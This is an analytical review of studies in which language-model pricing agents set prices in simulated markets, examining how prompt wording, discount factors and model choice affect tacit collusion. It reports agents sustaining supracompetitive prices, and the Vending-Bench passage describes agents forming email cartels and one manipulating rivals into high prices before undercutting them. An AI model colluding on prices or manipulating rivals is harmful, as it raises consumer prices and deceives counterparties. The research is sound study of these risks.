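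The agents themselves gave similar advice for other reasons. One agent with the profit prompt planned to avoid radical price changes in order to keep customers' trust. Some plans under the undercutting prompt advised against large cuts because they had added little to profit, a reason that a myopic firm could accept. A direct test would keep the advice fixed and vary only the reason. If advice against cutting prices raised prices more when the stated reason was a future price war than when it was a lower margin today, the prospect of retaliation would be having an effect of its own. Fish and colleagues did not run this comparison, and Garra skipped implantation because of the cost.

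The timing of the experiments also limits what we can learn from them. They measure a single price in the first 13 periods, when the agents are still trying out very different prices, while the main result concerns periods 251 to 300. An increase of 0.04 might disappear in the next period, or grow if the rival followed it. Continuing the altered runs for another 50 periods would have shown which. The effect might also be smaller later, when an agent has 100 periods of its own results to consult besides its notes.

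Explicit mentions of price wars are far too rare to explain the price gap between the two prompts. Agents with the profit prompt wrote about 47 more such sentences than the others, out of 12,600 plans in each group. Even if each of these extra sentences raised the next price by 0.039, the average price would rise by less than 0.0002.

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences are few. They suggest that the profit prompt generally predisposes agents to avoid price wars, though the agents seldom say so. As evidence, they cite the smaller effect of the price-war sentences under the profit prompt (0.020, compared with 0.058). If those agents were already avoiding price wars, telling them to do so would have little further effect.

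This is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if the profit prompt kept prices high for a reason other than fear of price wars, such as a reluctance to experiment. An agent that already charges a high price has less to gain from raising it further and more room to lower it. This would also explain why the undercutting sentences had a larger effect under the profit prompt.

The results suggest that the wording affected prices partly through the agents' notes. Both implants replaced the notes of the two groups with the same text, and both narrowed the price gap between the groups, by 0.038 for the price-war sentences and by 0.025 for the undercutting sentences. The opening instructions and the market records still differed, so the narrowing probably came from the notes. But those notes covered many subjects besides price wars, including which prices had worked so far and which to test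 next. How often agents mention price wars also doesn't reliably predict what they charge. Fish and colleagues later told some agents to prefer earlier profit. These agents wrote about price wars at least as often as agents with the profit prompt, but their prices were about the same as under the undercutting prompt.

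## The same instructions given to newer and different models

Most of the evidence on the two wordings comes from GPT-4, now an old model. A company that uses a language model to set prices today would use a newer one, quite possibly from another maker. If the profit prompt raises prices by changing the agent's objective, a similar price gap should appear in any model that understands the instruction. The gap could shrink or vanish in other models if the prompt instead works through a tendency GPT-4 acquired in training.

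Testing several wordings on several models in the same market would most cleanly separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the model, but researchers have done only part of this. Fish and colleagues tried both prompts on GPT-4, and Garra tried both on a DeepSeek model. The other experiments in this section change the model but use a single wording.

### GPT-5.2 with the profit prompt

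In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated half of their main experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The model can reason at length before it answers, and they set it to "high" effort. Both firms had the profit prompt. Over the last 50 periods of 21 runs, the average price was 1.79, and each firm earned an average of 27.19 per hundred potential customers. Each would earn 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under joint monopoly.

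High prices therefore persisted through two years of progress in language models, which counts against the idea that they were a mistake better reasoning would correct. But the GPT-5.2 agents earned less than GPT-4 agents with the same prompt, which had earned close to the joint-monopoly profit. The GPT-5.2 average is slightly below the 28.6 that GPT-4 agents earned with the undercutting prompt.

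Fish and colleagues describe both the price and the profit as about halfway between competition and joint monopoly. That description fits the profit, which was 43 per cent of the way to the joint-monopoly level, better than the price, which was 70 per cent of the way. The two averages also don't describe a typical run. If both firms had charged the average price of 1.79 in every period, each would have earned about 32.5, which is more than the average profit. The median price (1.72) was below the average and the median profit (29.19) was above it. This is probably because a few runs had prices far above the joint-monopoly level, which raised the average price and would have lowered the average profit by driving customers away.

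The researchers did not test GPT-5.2 with the undercutting prompt, so the experiment shows that high prices persist in a newer model, but not whether the wording still affects them. GPT-5.2 might charge 1.79 under either prompt, or it might compete hard when the prompt mentions undercutting. The set-up also differed slightly between the two models. GPT-4 received its goal in the same message as the market data, whereas GPT-5.2 received it in a system prompt, a separate message that developers use for standing instructions. The change of model may therefore not explain all of the fall in profit.

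### Both wordings on DeepSeek-V3.1

Garra could not afford GPT-4 and looked for a cheaper model that could set sensible prices when it had no competitor. DeepSeek-V3 could not, but its successor, DeepSeek-V3.1, could. Garra left the market, the prompts and the agent's two files unchanged and ran 21 duopolies with each wording. The whole project, including later tests of ways to lower prices, cost about 100 dollars.

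The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt (p = 0.00006) and to higher profits (p = 0.00005). This is the best evidence that the wording effect is not limited to GPT-4. The level of prices was much lower, however. With the profit prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, and one run (about 5 per cent) ended above the joint-monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level, and 29 per cent of runs ended above it.

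For the seven runs per wording in which the currency was not rescaled, Garra reports average prices of 1.73 with the profit prompt and 1.40 with the undercutting prompt. The gap is nearly three quarters of the distance from the competitive price to the joint-monopoly price. The 1.73 average may be a little higher than the average for all 21 profit-prompt runs, because prices were above the competitive level in all seven of these runs but in only nine of the other 14. However, Garra found no significant difference between the currency scales.

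Impatience does not easily explain a price of 1.40. Against a rival charging 1.40, a firm that cares only about today's profit would do best by charging about 1.44, and a patient firm has no reason to go lower unless it is punishing its rival. The undercutting prompt seems to have led these agents to cut prices further than was good for them under any discount factor. The mistake would have been easy to miss, because moving from 1.40 to 1.44 raises a firm's profit by only about 1 per cent. But when both firms make this mistake, each earns about 15 per cent less than under competition. At least part of the gap between the wordings in DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore comes from differences in how far the agents overdid their price cuts.

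The choice of model mattered about as much as the wording of the prompt. DeepSeek agents with the profit prompt charged about as much (1.73) as GPT-4 agents with the undercutting prompt (1.69). On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the joint-monopoly price, the profit prompt produced about 0.57 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.70 with GPT-5.2, while the Gemini agents that Bichler and colleagues tested came close to 1. A principal who tests a prompt on one model and later uses the same prompt with another could see prices move by a large part of the distance between competition and monopoly.

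### Seven models and a goal without "long run"

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) used a third wording of the prompt to compare more models in *EconEvals*, a set of economic tests for language models that includes tests of collusiveness and patience. Three of the five researchers also wrote the original GPT-4 study. For the collusiveness test, they put two copies of the same model in the standard test market for 300 periods. They ran 21 duopolies per model, except for GPT-4.1, which had 12.

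The instructions tell the agent to "price in a way that maximizes the user's profits". They do not mention the long run or point out that lower prices lead to more sales. They urge the agent to explore every option thoroughly and warn that settling on the wrong price would be costly, so their advice on exploration is closer to the undercutting prompt's than to the profit prompt's. Unlike the GPT-4 agent, which receives everything in one prompt, this agent requests the market record and its old notes through software tools.

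Each run gets a score on the same scale from 0 to 1, based on its average price over the last 50 periods. Prices outside the range count as 0 or 1. Each model also went through three single-seller trials.

| Model | Average collusiveness score | Standard deviation between runs | Single-seller runs that found the best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.28 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 0.24 | 3 of 3 |
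| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.39 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.27 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 3 of 3 |

With identical instructions, the models' average scores ranged from almost fully competitive to well over halfway to joint monopoly. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both found the best price every time they had no rival, so basic competence alone does not explain the large difference between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is harder to interpret because it never settled on the best price, even without a rival.

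Each company's newer models scored lower than its older ones. The differences are clear for OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude models, but less certain for Google's Gemini models, whose scores varied a lot between runs. This may be partly because newer models explore better, since agents that stop testing prices early can get stuck at high ones. In another EconEvals task, buying equipment on a budget, newer reasoning models tried a larger share of distinct plans than older ones.

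GPT-5, without "long run" in its instructions, priced almost competitively, scoring 0.04, while GPT-5.2, with the profit prompt, scored 0.70 on nearly the same scale. This gap is not strong evidence that a long-run goal raises prices, because GPT-5.2 is also a later version and ran at high effort rather than GPT-5's default, and the two agents had different tools and notes. The EconEvals paper mentions the effort level and the agent's design when it notes the contrast, but not the change in wording.

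### Four makers' models with the same long-run goal

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, placed four firms in the market instead of two. Lee used the cheapest model offered by each of four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. The four firms either all used the same model, were split evenly between two models, or each used a different one. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

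Lee calls the instructions a trimmed version of the profit prompt. They omit the sentence that sets that prompt apart and keep only a goal of maximising cumulative profit "over the long run", a few market facts and a statement that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds. The experiment therefore tests something close to the goal that both GPT-4 prompts shared. Each agent saw the last 20 periods and its own short notes.

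With four firms, the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price rises to 2.05. Collusion also takes more patience, because a firm that undercuts can win customers from three rivals at once. Under a grim trigger, the critical discount factor for the joint-monopoly price is about 0.56, up from 0.39 with two firms.

The table shows markets where all four firms used the same model. The profit index is 0 at competitive profit and 1 at joint-monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if prices hardly changed in its last 50 periods.

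| Model in all four firms | Opening price | Average price, last 50 periods | Profit index | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 (average) | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 (average) | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |

Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model. The instructions were the same, so the differences between these markets must come from the models. But an experiment with one prompt cannot show that the wording matters less than the model, and another wording might change the order of the models. More important for the question of patience, prices differed widely even though every model was asked for long-run profit. Equally patient firms can settle at different prices, but some of these outcomes do not fit patience at all.

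In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all the firms opened at 3.00 and stayed there. At that price, each earns about 0.034 per potential customer, less than half the competitive profit of 0.0815. A firm that cut its price to about 1.79 would earn about 0.54 in that period, sixteen times as much. It would still earn more than before the cut if its rivals then charged the competitive price forever, so the threat of a return to competition doesn't make staying at 3.00 worthwhile at any discount factor. The agents' notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium, but the agents had just stopped experimenting at their opening price.

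The GPT-5 nano markets had the highest average price, but their sellers earned less than the competitive profit. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two they fell below cost. Lee found no profit calculations in the agents' plans, only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices. An agent like this might well fail the single-seller trial that Fish and colleagues used to choose GPT-4, so its high prices are weak evidence of how capable agents respond to a long-run goal.

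Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to pricing as a well-informed cartel would. Its firms settled on a common price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 10 to 15 periods, and 17 of 20 runs earned close to the joint-monopoly profit. Yet its agents seldom wrote about retaliation. Across all the markets in the study, Claude agents used the words "price war" in their notes in about 4 per cent of periods, compared with 53 per cent for DeepSeek agents, whose prices were far lower when they competed only with each other. This is further evidence that writing about price wars does not reliably predict how high an agent will price.

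The agents' responses to price cuts also fit poorly with a threat of punishment. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude firms that a rival had just undercut lowered their own prices in the next period about half the time. After period 30, Gemini firms did so 22 per cent of the time and Claude firms 18 per cent. The later figures are not conclusive, because Lee counted any undercut of a cent or more, and a patient firm might sensibly ignore a very small one. But the high prices in these markets seem to result more from the agents' starting prices and when they stopped adjusting them than from a strategy of punishing rivals.

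### Who gains when the models differ

Lee found no general effect on collusion from mixing different models in a market. The average profit index was 0.31 with mixed models and 0.40 with a single model, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). The comparison matters because competing sellers often buy their software from different companies, which could make collusion harder if their agents respond to each other in unexpected ways.

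The combination of models mattered more. Markets with two Gemini firms and two Claude firms reached 0.92, higher than either model reached alone, and left consumers about as badly off as under joint monopoly. Markets with one firm from each maker averaged 0.02, and half of them ended with profits near the competitive level. Lee suggests that Gemini raises prices in a mixed market because it starts with the highest price and stops lowering it early, so the others settle at higher prices too. This is plausible, but in Lee's main test, no effect for an individual pair of models remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

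GPT-5 nano had a clearer effect. Only 11 of the 100 runs with it settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Two firms that kept changing their prices were enough to keep the others changing theirs, even when the others were Gemini firms, which nearly always settled among themselves.

The firms that kept prices high did not earn the most. In markets with two Gemini firms and two DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. That six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek firms a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini firms. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT-5 nano. Lee reports the same order in markets with all four models, although Claude actually earned slightly more than DeepSeek there (0.16 compared with 0.12).

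Economists call this pattern price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price high and its rivals profit by charging slightly less. It also resembles the GPT-4 duopolies in which the two firms had different prompts and the one with the lower price earned more. In Lee's markets, a similar split arose among firms with identical instructions, so a regulator who compared only the prompts could not tell which firm led prices up and which gained most.

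### Agents that can send messages

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. In a competitive version called Arena, several agents sell at the same location and can communicate by email, not only through their prices. Some have openly agreed on prices. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported a reversal of this trend in the company's other business simulations, where Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost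 them $1.50, then charged $2.14 itself, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the same test, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi K3. Agreements made by email are not tacit collusion, and an agent that immediately breaks one shows little fear of retaliation. Andon Labs also did not vary the horizon, so these runs cannot show whether a longer-term goal makes agents more likely to form cartels or keep to them.

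## A sentence telling the agents to prefer earlier profit

Fish and colleagues gave every agent in their main experiment a long-run goal, so those runs did not test what happens when a principal cares less about the future. Joseph Harrington, an economist who has written about collusion, proposed a test. Fish and colleagues started with the undercutting prompt (P2), which had produced the lower prices, and replaced the sentence that made long-run profit the top priority. In the new version, the earlier-profit prompt (P3), the goal is to maximise profit "over many periods" while recognising that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Fish and colleagues wanted to know whether this instruction to discount the future would lower prices, as it should if high prices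 depend on patience.

### Prices that hardly moved

In March and April 2025, the researchers ran 12 duopolies in which both agents had the earlier-profit prompt, with four runs at each currency scale. The table compares the last 50 periods of these runs with the earlier results for the undercutting prompt. Profits are per firm per hundred potential customers.

| | Undercutting prompt (P2), 21 runs | Earlier-profit prompt (P3), 12 runs |
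|---|---|---|
| Average price | 1.689 | 1.685 |
| Median price | 1.663 | 1.680 |
| Average profit | 28.62 | 28.25 |
| Median profit | 28.36 | 28.94 |

The averages are slightly lower with the earlier-profit prompt and the medians slightly higher, so there is no sign of an effect in either direction. Fish and colleagues treat the result as further evidence that the tendency towards supracompetitive prices is robust. A principal who deletes "in the long run" from a prompt like this one and adds a preference for earlier profit should therefore not count on GPT-4 charging less.

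With 12 runs, the experiment could still have missed a moderate effect. In the later EconEvals tests, the standard deviation of prices between runs of the same model was mostly between 0.08 and 0.18. If GPT-4's runs vary as much, comparing 12 runs with 21 could easily fail to detect a price drop of 0.06, and perhaps one of 0.13, which is more than a quarter of the gap between the competitive and joint-monopoly prices.

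The two groups of runs were also more than a year apart; those with the undercutting prompt date from December 2023 and January 2024. Fish and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4, so the model is unlikely to have changed, but they do not say whether the instruction was in the same message as the market data, as in the main experiment, or in a system prompt, as with GPT-5.2.

### More sentences about price wars

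The agents' plans did change, but unexpectedly, they showed more concern about price wars. Agents with the earlier-profit prompt wrote 94 sentences containing "price war" or "pricing war", and the researchers' embedding method classified 91 of them as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. Plans written under this prompt were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars as plans written under the undercutting prompt (p < 0.001), and 1.2 times as likely as plans written under the profit prompt, although the latter difference was not statistically significant.

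A less patient agent should give less weight to the risk of a price war, because most of the cost comes later. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to reduce its importance, made the model "think" about it more. This would have pushed prices up and offset any reduction from the preference for earlier profit. They compare the effect to ironic process theory, the psychologist Daniel Wegner's explanation of why trying not to think about something often brings it to mind.

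The comparison with Wegner's theory is loose, because the prompt contains no instruction to avoid thinking about anything. The undercutting prompt also includes the words "in the long run", so the agents in both groups had a reminder of the future in every period. The conjecture depends on two opposite effects on price that happen to be almost equal, and there is no separate evidence for either. A simpler explanation is that the new sentence had little effect on prices.

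The p-value may overstate the evidence for an increase in price-war sentences, because it comes from Fisher's exact test, which treats every plan as an independent observation. The 12 runs produced 7,200 plans. At the rate found under the undercutting prompt, these would have contained about 50 sentences about avoiding price wars. The actual count was about 41 higher, and a single agent that repeated itself for 41 periods would account for the whole difference. Counting how many of the 24 agents ever mentioned a price war would better show how widespread the change was.

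The agents wrote about 13 such sentences per thousand plans, compared with 7 under the undercutting prompt. Even if this increase is real, the sentences are again too rare to have kept prices up on their own. Any upward push on prices would have to come mostly from reasoning that the agents did not write down.

A better test of the conjecture would compare two prompts that ask only for profit in the current period. One would not mention later periods, and the other would add that profit in later periods is worthless. The goal is the same, so a rational agent should charge the same price under both. If mentioning the future has an ironic effect, agents given the second prompt should write more about price wars and charge higher prices.

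### How little the new sentence asks for

A preference for earlier profit means only that the discount factor is below 1, so the factor could be 0.95, 0.6 or 0.2. Any firm that can earn interest on its money has this preference, so the sentence may have added nothing to what the agents would have assumed about an ordinary business.

In the test market, firms need a discount factor of 0.39 to sustain the joint-monopoly price under a grim trigger, well below both 0.95 and 0.6. The agents with the undercutting prompt charged an average of 1.69, well below the monopoly price. Firms can sustain 1.69 with a discount factor of only about 0.17, or about 0.20 if they punish an undercut with just one period at the competitive price. An agent could therefore follow the new instruction, discount the future heavily, and still have good reason to charge 1.69.

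Standard theory thus gives no reason to expect mild discounting to lower the price, so the lack of a change does not show that GPT-4 ignores its principal's time horizon. A patient agent, a moderately impatient agent and an agent that ignored the sentence could all have produced the same result.

The choice of starting prompt further weakened the test. The profit prompt had led to higher prices, which take more patience to sustain, so adding a preference for earlier profit to that prompt would have left more room for prices to fall. Much of the rest of the edited prompt also encourages the agent to look ahead. The goal still covers "many periods", the agent may take risks now to gather data for later, and it should settle only on the strategy that yields "the most profits possible", with no mention of when they arrive. The new sentence also drops the words "TOP PRIORITY", so the two prompts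 differ in emphasis as well as in time horizon.

Fish and colleagues cite Harrington's *Collusion among asymmetric firms* (1989) for the expectation that perfectly rational agents would respond to an instruction to discount the future. Harrington's model concerns firms with different discount factors, and its results depend on how low those factors are. Andersson explains in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (2006) that the firms in this model bargain over a price and how to divide the market. If both have discount factors above 0.5, they divide it equally, and the exact values don't affect the agreement. So in that range, the model also predicts no effect from mild discounting.

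Andersson shows why lower values matter in a closely related model. The two firms sell identical products, so a firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole market for one period and then earns nothing once the punishment begins. Write *M* for the total profit per period at the collusive price and *s* for one firm's share of it. Keeping to the agreement is worth *sM*/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth *M*, so the firm keeps to the agreement only if

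$$s\ge 1-\delta.$$

The two shares must add up to 1, so collusion is possible only if the two discount factors add up to at least 1. For example, firms with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 can collude if the impatient firm gets at least 70 per cent of the market. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, prove a general version for *n* firms, in which the average discount factor must exceed (*n* − 1)/*n*. This threshold is one half for two firms and three quarters for four.

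In these results, one impatient firm is enough to end collusion when the firms must split the market equally. If they can split it unequally, a patient firm may be able to keep an impatient one in the agreement by giving up customers to it. Language-model agents that cannot communicate could shift customers only by charging different prices, and their products are not identical, so the exact thresholds do not carry over. Still, even if a prompt did make one agent impatient, prices might not fall to the competitive level. Fish and colleagues gave both agents the earlier-profit prompt in every run, so they did not test this case.

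### Experiments with shrinking payments

Fish and colleagues also cite evidence that discounting reduces collusion among people. In *An Experimental Test of Discount-Rate Effects on Collusive Behaviour in Duopoly Markets* (1993), Feinberg and Husted had subjects play competing firms. They first tried to get the subjects to collude without discounting, then made the payoffs decline each period at a discount rate of 25 or 150 per cent (a discount factor of 0.8 or 0.4). Collusion was less likely at higher discount rates.

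Feinberg and Husted's treatment was much stronger than the sentence given to GPT-4, because it shrank the subjects' own payments by a known amount. The game also had a fixed chance of continuing after each round, which lowered the effective discount factors further. Bruttel (2009), in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, points out that their change in discounting crossed the critical value, so collusion was an equilibrium in one treatment but not in another. The earlier-profit prompt gives no reason to think that GPT-4 crossed a critical value.

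The evidence from 1993 is also fairly weak. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó objects that the effect was small, the subjects earned little, and the basic payoffs differed between treatments. His own experiment gives better evidence that crossing the threshold matters. Pairs of subjects repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and after each round the game had a known chance of continuing, which works like a discount factor. Under a grim trigger, cooperation requires a continuation chance of at least 0.54 with one payoff table and 0.45 with a second, slightly different one. When the actual chance was 0.5, both players cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time with the first table and almost 19 per cent with the second.

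A later experiment with mild discounting is a closer human parallel to the GPT-4 test. In *An Experimental Test of Tradeoffs between Discount Rates and Number of Firms* (Feinberg, Husted and Waskiewicz, 2017), students chose how much to produce, and higher output meant lower prices. Two firms would produce 42 units in total if they colluded perfectly and 56 in the one-shot equilibrium. Average output was 54.4 units in 42 markets without discounting and 55.4 in 15 markets where payoffs fell by 10 per cent each round, and the difference was not statistically significant. The discount factor of 0.9 was well above the critical value of 0.53, so standard theory did not require output to change. The students also barely colluded without discounting, so discounting had little collusion to remove.

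Bruttel used the same discount factor in two pricing games and varied the critical value, keeping it below the actual discount factor in both. In theory, collusion should have been equally stable in both games, but subjects undercut significantly more often when the critical value was higher, perhaps because cheating was more tempting when colluding was only slightly more profitable. If language models respond similarly, even mild discounting might lower their prices somewhat. The GPT-4 result does not support this idea, but an experiment with 12 runs could easily miss a small effect.

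### Wording a stronger test

A sharper prompt would state how much less later profit is worth, and a discount of 5 per cent per period would be too small to matter. With a discount factor of 0.1, the highest price that a grim trigger can sustain is 1.60, only 0.09 below what the agents were already charging. With a discount factor of 0, the predicted price is 1.47, a fall of 0.22 that a dozen runs would have a good chance of detecting. The simplest wording for a discount factor of 0 is that only profit in the current period matters and that profit in any later period is worth nothing to the user.

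The comparison group should receive the same text, but with a high discount factor instead of a low one, in the same kind of message and in the same months. The researchers would also need to remove the phrase "many periods" and decide how to handle exploration, since a myopic principal has no reason to give up current profit for it, but agents that don't explore may get stuck at high prices. Giving both groups the same market information at the start, such as a table of profits at different prices, would reduce this problem.

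Shrinking the profits in the market record, as the human experiments did with payments, would be harder. The record rounds profits to two decimals, so at a discount factor of 0.95 a profit of 28 would appear as zero after about 170 periods. Feinberg and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried a discount rate of 50 per cent. Payoffs fell from almost 80 cents to 10 cents by the sixth round, and the students behaved inconsistently. Some may have tried to maximise their joint profit before it disappeared, although heavy discounting should discourage this.

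## A discount factor written into the prompt

Keppo and colleagues tested a much larger change in patience than the one requested in the earlier-profit sentence. Their prompt states the discount factor as a number, which was 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic agents. A discount factor of 0 makes later profit worth nothing. Two myopic agents settled at the competitive price, 1.47, and two patient agents settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22 per cent higher.

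This is the most direct test so far of whether a principal can make a pricing agent patient by telling it to be. The results fit the theory of repeated games well for the first model but badly for a second, which suggests that the discount factor in the prompt may affect the agent's behavior in a cruder way than by setting the weight on next period's profit.

### How the agents learned their discount factor

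The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek made it by training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5, to reason like the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Apart from the discount factor, the prompt gave each agent much the same information as in the GPT-4 experiments.

*Essays on emerging technologies and sustainability* (Li, 2026) includes the study as a dissertation chapter and prints the prompt in full. The agent's top priority is to maximise its own profit "in the long run". The line "Discount factor (delta) 0.95" appears below the cost per unit, with no explanation of what the number means.

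Li prints only this patient version of the prompt. Keppo and colleagues say the myopic agent was told to maximise only immediate profit, but not whether its prompt kept the words "in the long run". If it did, the agent was given two conflicting horizons and followed the discount factor. If that wording changed too, the difference in prices cannot be attributed to the discount factor alone.

The researchers first checked that the model could set sensible prices. With the demand formula in the prompt, it came within 5 per cent of the right price in 88 of 100 answers about a duopoly and 96 of 100 about a monopoly. Without the formula, a lone seller settled on 1.82 by period 224, close to the best price of 1.80. This makes it less likely that prices in the duopolies were high because the model couldn't price well. But the lone seller needed more time than the duopolies usually had, and it had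 no rival whose price kept changing.

Each pairing of agents had ten runs. Patient pairs met the convergence condition (prices within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods) after 195 periods on average, and myopic pairs after 159. Keppo and colleagues sometimes call this the condition for sustained collusion, but the myopic pairs met it at the competitive price. It compares the two sellers' prices with each other, not with their earlier prices, so two prices that fell together would also meet it. Most runs stopped soon after the sellers' prices came together, so they give little evidence of how long a price of 1.80 would last.

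### Patient and myopic pairs

The table shows the results for the DeepSeek model and for a smaller repeat, with five runs per pairing, using GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Keppo and colleagues report prices, and the profits here are what each firm would earn per potential customer if both charged the average price. For comparison, each firm earns 0.223 under competition and 0.3375 under joint monopoly.

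| Model | Pairing | Average price | Standard deviation between runs | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Both patient | 1.80 | 0.027 | 0.327 |
| DeepSeek | Both myopic | 1.47 | 0.012 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek | One of each | 1.62 | 0.023 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | Both patient | 2.31 | 0.029 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5-mini | Both myopic | 1.05 | 0.045 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5-mini | One of each | 2.00 | 0.032 | 0.333 |

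Final prices in the DeepSeek runs varied too little within each group for chance to explain the gap between patient and myopic pairs. The gap is nearly three quarters of the distance from the competitive price to the joint-monopoly price. The myopic pairs priced as two firms with no interest in the future should. The patient pairs collected about nine tenths of the extra profit available from joint monopoly, at a price that a grim-trigger strategy can sustain with any discount factor above 0.26.

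Keppo and colleagues did not run a pair whose prompt had no discount factor, so it is less clear whether the 0.95 raised prices, the 0 lowered them, or both. Several other models have priced well above the competitive level without a discount factor in their prompts, so the 0 probably accounts for at least part of the difference. A principal who writes 0.95 into a prompt may therefore get much the same prices as one who leaves the discount factor out.

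The prompt's wording may also lead the agent to recall textbook results instead of comparing profits across periods. It tells the agent that it is a seller "in an oligopolistic market" and labels the discount factor "delta", as a textbook chapter on collusion would. A model trained on such chapters might recall that firms collude when delta is high and compete when it is 0, and set its prices to match. One patient agent wrote that its discount factor "stresses future gains without engaging in a ruinous price war", which is consistent with either recall or calculation. This matters to a principal because an agent that has only learned to associate a number with a style of pricing may behave strangely in a market that the textbook does not cover.

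The opening prices may also have affected where the sellers ended up. In the patient run that the paper describes in detail, one seller opened at 5.00 and the other at 1.80. The first lowered its price, the second stayed between 1.80 and 2.00 during the early experimenting, and both ended within a cent of 1.80. The second seller may have worked out that 1.80 was worth defending, or it may never have looked hard for a better price.

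### GPT-5-mini overshoots in both directions

Keppo and colleagues describe GPT-5-mini's results as more extreme but similar in pattern, because patient pairs again charged more than myopic ones. The results look quite different when measured by profit.

A myopic firm maximizes today's profit. At a price of 1.05, the sellers kept five cents of margin on each unit and earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. If either had raised its price to 1.33 while its rival stayed at 1.05, it would have earned 0.079 in that same period, about three and a half times what it earned at 1.05. No discount factor explains why a firm would pass up that profit. Low prices can serve as punishment, but a myopic firm has no reason to give up profit to punish a rival.

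The patient pairs instead priced too high. At 2.31 each seller earned 0.239, only 7 per cent more than under competition, because so many customers had stopped buying. Each would have earned the same if both had charged about 1.51. A seller that cut its price from 2.31 to 1.76 while its rival did not would have more than doubled its profit for one period. Under a grim trigger the critical discount factor at 2.31 is 0.94, so firms with a discount factor of 0.95 can just sustain the price, but only if they threaten to compete for around 40 periods after a cut. Patient firms that understood this market would choose 1.92, which is far more profitable and far easier to sustain.

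The discount factor seems to have switched GPT-5-mini agents between competing hard and keeping prices up, and in both cases they went much further than served their goal. GPT-5-mini agents told to avoid collusion ended at about the same price as the myopic ones, which also suggests a general setting for how hard to compete.

A simple rule of pricing slightly below the opponent would explain much of this. One myopic DeepSeek agent planned to do so if its opponent raised its price. When two sellers both follow this rule, they push prices down until almost no margin is left, as the myopic GPT-5-mini pairs did. A seller that follows it against a patient seller holding its price near 2.00 will charge just under 2.00. The mixed GPT-5-mini pairs averaged 2.00, and since the two prices had to be within 5 per cent of each other, the myopic agent must have charged at least 1.95, even though its best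 price for a single period would have been about 1.70.

This is a conjecture, since the plan comes from the other model. Textbook competition between sellers of identical products also drives prices down to cost, and the agents aren't told in the prompt that their products differ. But either explanation fits the GPT-5-mini prices better than a discount factor does. Agents given the same myopic instruction charged almost twice as much against a patient rival as against a myopic one. A firm maximising today's profit would also have charged more against the patient rival, but only 1.70 instead of 1.33.

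### No values between 0 and 0.95

Keppo and colleagues tested only discount factors of 0 and 0.95, so their experiments cannot show that outcomes vary monotonically in the specified discount factor, as they claim, meaning that prices always rise as the number rises. Mixed pairs, with one patient and one myopic seller, ended at an intermediate price with both DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini, but this does not show how moderately patient sellers would price.

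Intermediate discount factors would be the best test of whether the agents discount. Under a grim trigger, agents that weigh future profit could keep charging 1.80 at a discount factor of 0.5 but not at 0.1. Agents that treat the number as a general signal of how cooperative to be might charge a price halfway between 1.47 and 1.80 at 0.5, which has no basis in theory. An agent that only checks whether the number is zero would charge 1.80 at both 0.1 and 0.5.

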